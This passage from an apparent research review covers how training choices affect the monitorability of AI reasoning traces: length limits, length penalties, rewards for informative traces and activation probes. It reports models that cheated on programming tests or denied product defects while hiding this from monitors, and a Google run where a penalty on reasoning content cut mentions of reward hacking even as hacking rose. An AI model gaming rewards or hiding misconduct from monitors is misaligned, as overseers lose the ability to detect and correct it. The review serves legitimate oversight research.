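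| 6,144 tokens | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 8,192 tokens | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

They suggest that longer responses during training encourage diffuse or redundant reasoning, which is harder to monitor.

This doesn't contradict OpenAI's result on reasoning effort, because the two experiments varied different things. OpenAI let the same trained model reason for longer, whereas Xiong and colleagues trained separate models under different limits. Both results could hold for the same models, as in this invented example:

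| | Low reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a 4,096-token limit | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Trained with an 8,192-token limit | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Each model is easier to monitor when it reasons for longer, but the one trained with the higher limit is harder to monitor at either level.

The results on training are harder to reconcile. Monitorability rose and fell with trace length in OpenAI's two runs, so raising the length limit might help if the model then writes more. But a higher limit doesn't guarantee longer traces, and the model may not have written more on the hinted questions.

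The monitors also differed. Xiong and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which may be more likely than GPT-5 Thinking to miss a brief mention of a hint in a long trace. If so, the higher limit would have made the evidence harder to find without removing it. Scoring the same traces with a stronger monitor would test this. The difference in results could also come from the much smaller model, the use of only mathematics as training data, or the tests' focus on hints.

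The two teams agree about the early part of training. Xiong and colleagues trained two small models on several kinds of data and found average gains of 0.06 to 0.17 in the first 300 steps. Over the next 500 steps, the change ranged from a loss of 0.04 to a gain of 0.09. But they measured the early gain at its peak, which makes the early improvement look larger and the later one smaller.

### What a length penalty removes

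Anwar and colleagues tested a length penalty on GPT-OSS-120B. They trained the model on science questions, with eight responses per question, and applied the penalty only when all eight were correct. Responses up to the median length lost nothing, and the longest lost one point. For example, if the median was 1,000 tokens and the longest response was 3,000, a 2,000-token response lost half a point.

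Another language model then rated the traces from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether they contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output. The monitorability score is the square root of the product of the two ratings.

| Test | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 |

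On GPQA-Diamond, the average trace shrank from 71 sentences to 24, while the average score fell by only 0.31, or 8%. A monitor could apparently do without much of the missing text. But the average could hide serious losses, because a drop of that size could mean either that every trace got slightly worse or that one in thirteen went from perfect to useless.

A second measurement suggests that the penalty removed more than padding. Anwar and colleagues used Du and colleagues' resampling method to find passages that clearly changed the probability of the model's answer. If the penalty had removed mainly padding, these passages should have made up a much larger share of the shorter traces. Their share went from 29.0% to 26.4%, a difference within the margin of error. The method misses routine calculation, so it can't show how much of the removed text was needed, but the penalty evidently didn't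 remove mainly the text that mattered least.

Results with Qwen3-4B are more favourable to length penalties. Researchers trained it on mathematics with Arora and Zanette's penalty, then gave it 5,000 MMLU questions with hints. The more the penalty had shortened the model's traces, the more often they gave the hint as a reason when it had changed the answer. Two other models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. Under the strongest penalty, about 59% of the increase remained after the researchers accounted for the shorter traces, and they have no convincing explanation for it.

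Arora and Zanette had reported the opposite effect, but their search for words such as "professor" also counted traces that mention a hint only to dismiss it.

The findings for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-4B are compatible because the tests measure different things. "The professor says D, so I'll choose D" is very short but gives the deciding reason. A physics derivation that skips two steps gets a lower coverage rating even if the model had no improper motive. A penalty can therefore remove intermediate steps while leaving the main reason in place, or even making it more prominent.

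The penalty on Qwen3-4B also had side effects. When the model had to count the spelling mistakes in a long text, its accuracy fell from 94% to 84%, partly because it began to check whole paragraphs instead of single words. In some programming tasks, the penalty led the model to leave out code that it should have copied unchanged. The model did not mention this shortcut in its trace, and a monitor that read the trace could not predict it.

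Length penalties leave a monitor less to read and may lead the model to state its reasons more directly, but they can also remove text that the monitor needs and the answer doesn't. Guan, Wang and colleagues also warn that these penalties give models an incentive to compress their reasoning, perhaps into a more efficient language than ordinary English. A mild penalty on easy questions seems defensible if the developer measures monitorability during training. These experiments provide little evidence about how far a developer could increase the penalty, because they used small models or, for GPT-OSS-120B, only 200 training steps.

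### Training for more informative traces

Anwar and colleagues also tried to restore what the penalty had removed. Their method samples several traces and outputs for the same question. It rewards a trace if the output that followed it is more likely after that trace than after the others:

reward = (1/length of output) × log [P(output | own trace) / average P(output | each sampled trace)]

Suppose the output is a single token, and its probability is 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of three others. The average over all four traces is 0.35, so the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the probability is 0.8 after every trace, the reward is zero. Interchangeable text, including most padding, therefore receives no reward. One drawback is that a careful derivation also receives almost no reward if the model always gives the same output to that question.

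A model could increase this reward by giving its traces a private meaning. To discourage this, the method limits how far training can change the outputs that follow from a given trace. It also doesn't use a monitor's feedback in training, so the model doesn't learn what a particular monitor misses.

On GPQA-Diamond, this training recovered 56% of the monitorability lost to compression and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. On AIME, it recovered only 24% and kept 73%. Rewarding longer traces alone was competitive in this experiment, so part of the recovery may have come just from longer traces.

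Longer traces did not help with two models that had learned to conceal misconduct. One cheated on programming tests, and the other denied product defects to customers.

| Model | Training | Average trace length in tokens | Misconduct the monitor caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | None | 53 | 1.4% |
| Programming | Reward for informative traces | 237 | 37.4% |
| Programming | Reward for longer traces | 233 | 3.9% |
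| Customer support | None | 124 | 39.5% |
| Customer support | Reward for informative traces | 122 | 93.1% |
| Customer support | Reward for longer traces | 374 | 38.8% |

The customer-support model became far easier to monitor without writing more. In both cases, a reward for length alone barely changed what the monitor caught. The informative-trace reward also reduced misconduct, with cheating on the programming tests falling from 86% to 27% of responses. The remaining cases may have been easier to detect, which could explain part of the improvement in monitoring.

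The training data can have a similar effect without a special reward. Xiong and colleagues first trained models on mathematics, programming and science, then for another 600 steps on prompts with precise instructions. The peak monitorability score rose from 0.54 to 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Better instruction following did not explain the increase. The scores also rose as the models' attention to the prompt increased. The prompt contained the hints, so some of the gain may not extend to misconduct that does not begin in the prompt.

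### When training penalises what the trace mentions

A small training run at Google, not part of any production model, shows how misleading a reasoning trace can become when the reward acts on its content. In that run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

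During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Over the same period, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, and the share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If hacks increased by 26%, as the signs of them did, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by how often hacking-related terms appeared would have thought hacking was decreasing when it was increasing.

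In a comparable run where the reasoning was not an input to the reward, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

This penalty targeted content rather than length, so the incident is not evidence that length penalties cause concealment. A length penalty penalizes an admission no more than any other sentence of the same length. It could still lead the model to drop admissions that don't help it answer, but it gives the model no particular reason to avoid them.

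### Reading activations as well as text

When a model's written reasoning lacks the relevant information, a monitor needs another source. Brauer and colleagues recovered intermediate results from the activations of a model that was writing only dots. They argue that monitorability should be treated as a property of the whole computation, not just of the words.

Activations can also help in monitoring ordinary traces. Anwar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-7B harmful requests from three benchmarks and tried to predict from partial traces whether its response would be safe. A linear probe on the activations reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses) of 69–74%, and the better of two text monitors reached 64–68%. The comparison favours the probe, because it learns from labelled examples of the task. Training the model to write more informative traces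 improved both kinds of monitor on all three benchmarks, so developers may not have to choose between informative text and readable activations.

Activation reading also has limits. A probe detects only what its training labels cover, while a text monitor can detect kinds of misconduct nobody anticipated. Brauer and colleagues' method needs no labels, but they tested it only on tasks that divide neatly into steps.

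For now, activations are most useful as a check on the text. If a probe finds a settled answer before the comparison of options in the trace is finished, the monitor shouldn't treat that comparison as the reason for the answer. Guan, Wang and colleagues designed their evaluations to work with activations as well as text, so developers could use these evaluations to measure how much a probe adds to reading the text. Probes may help most at low reasoning effort, where there is the least text to read.
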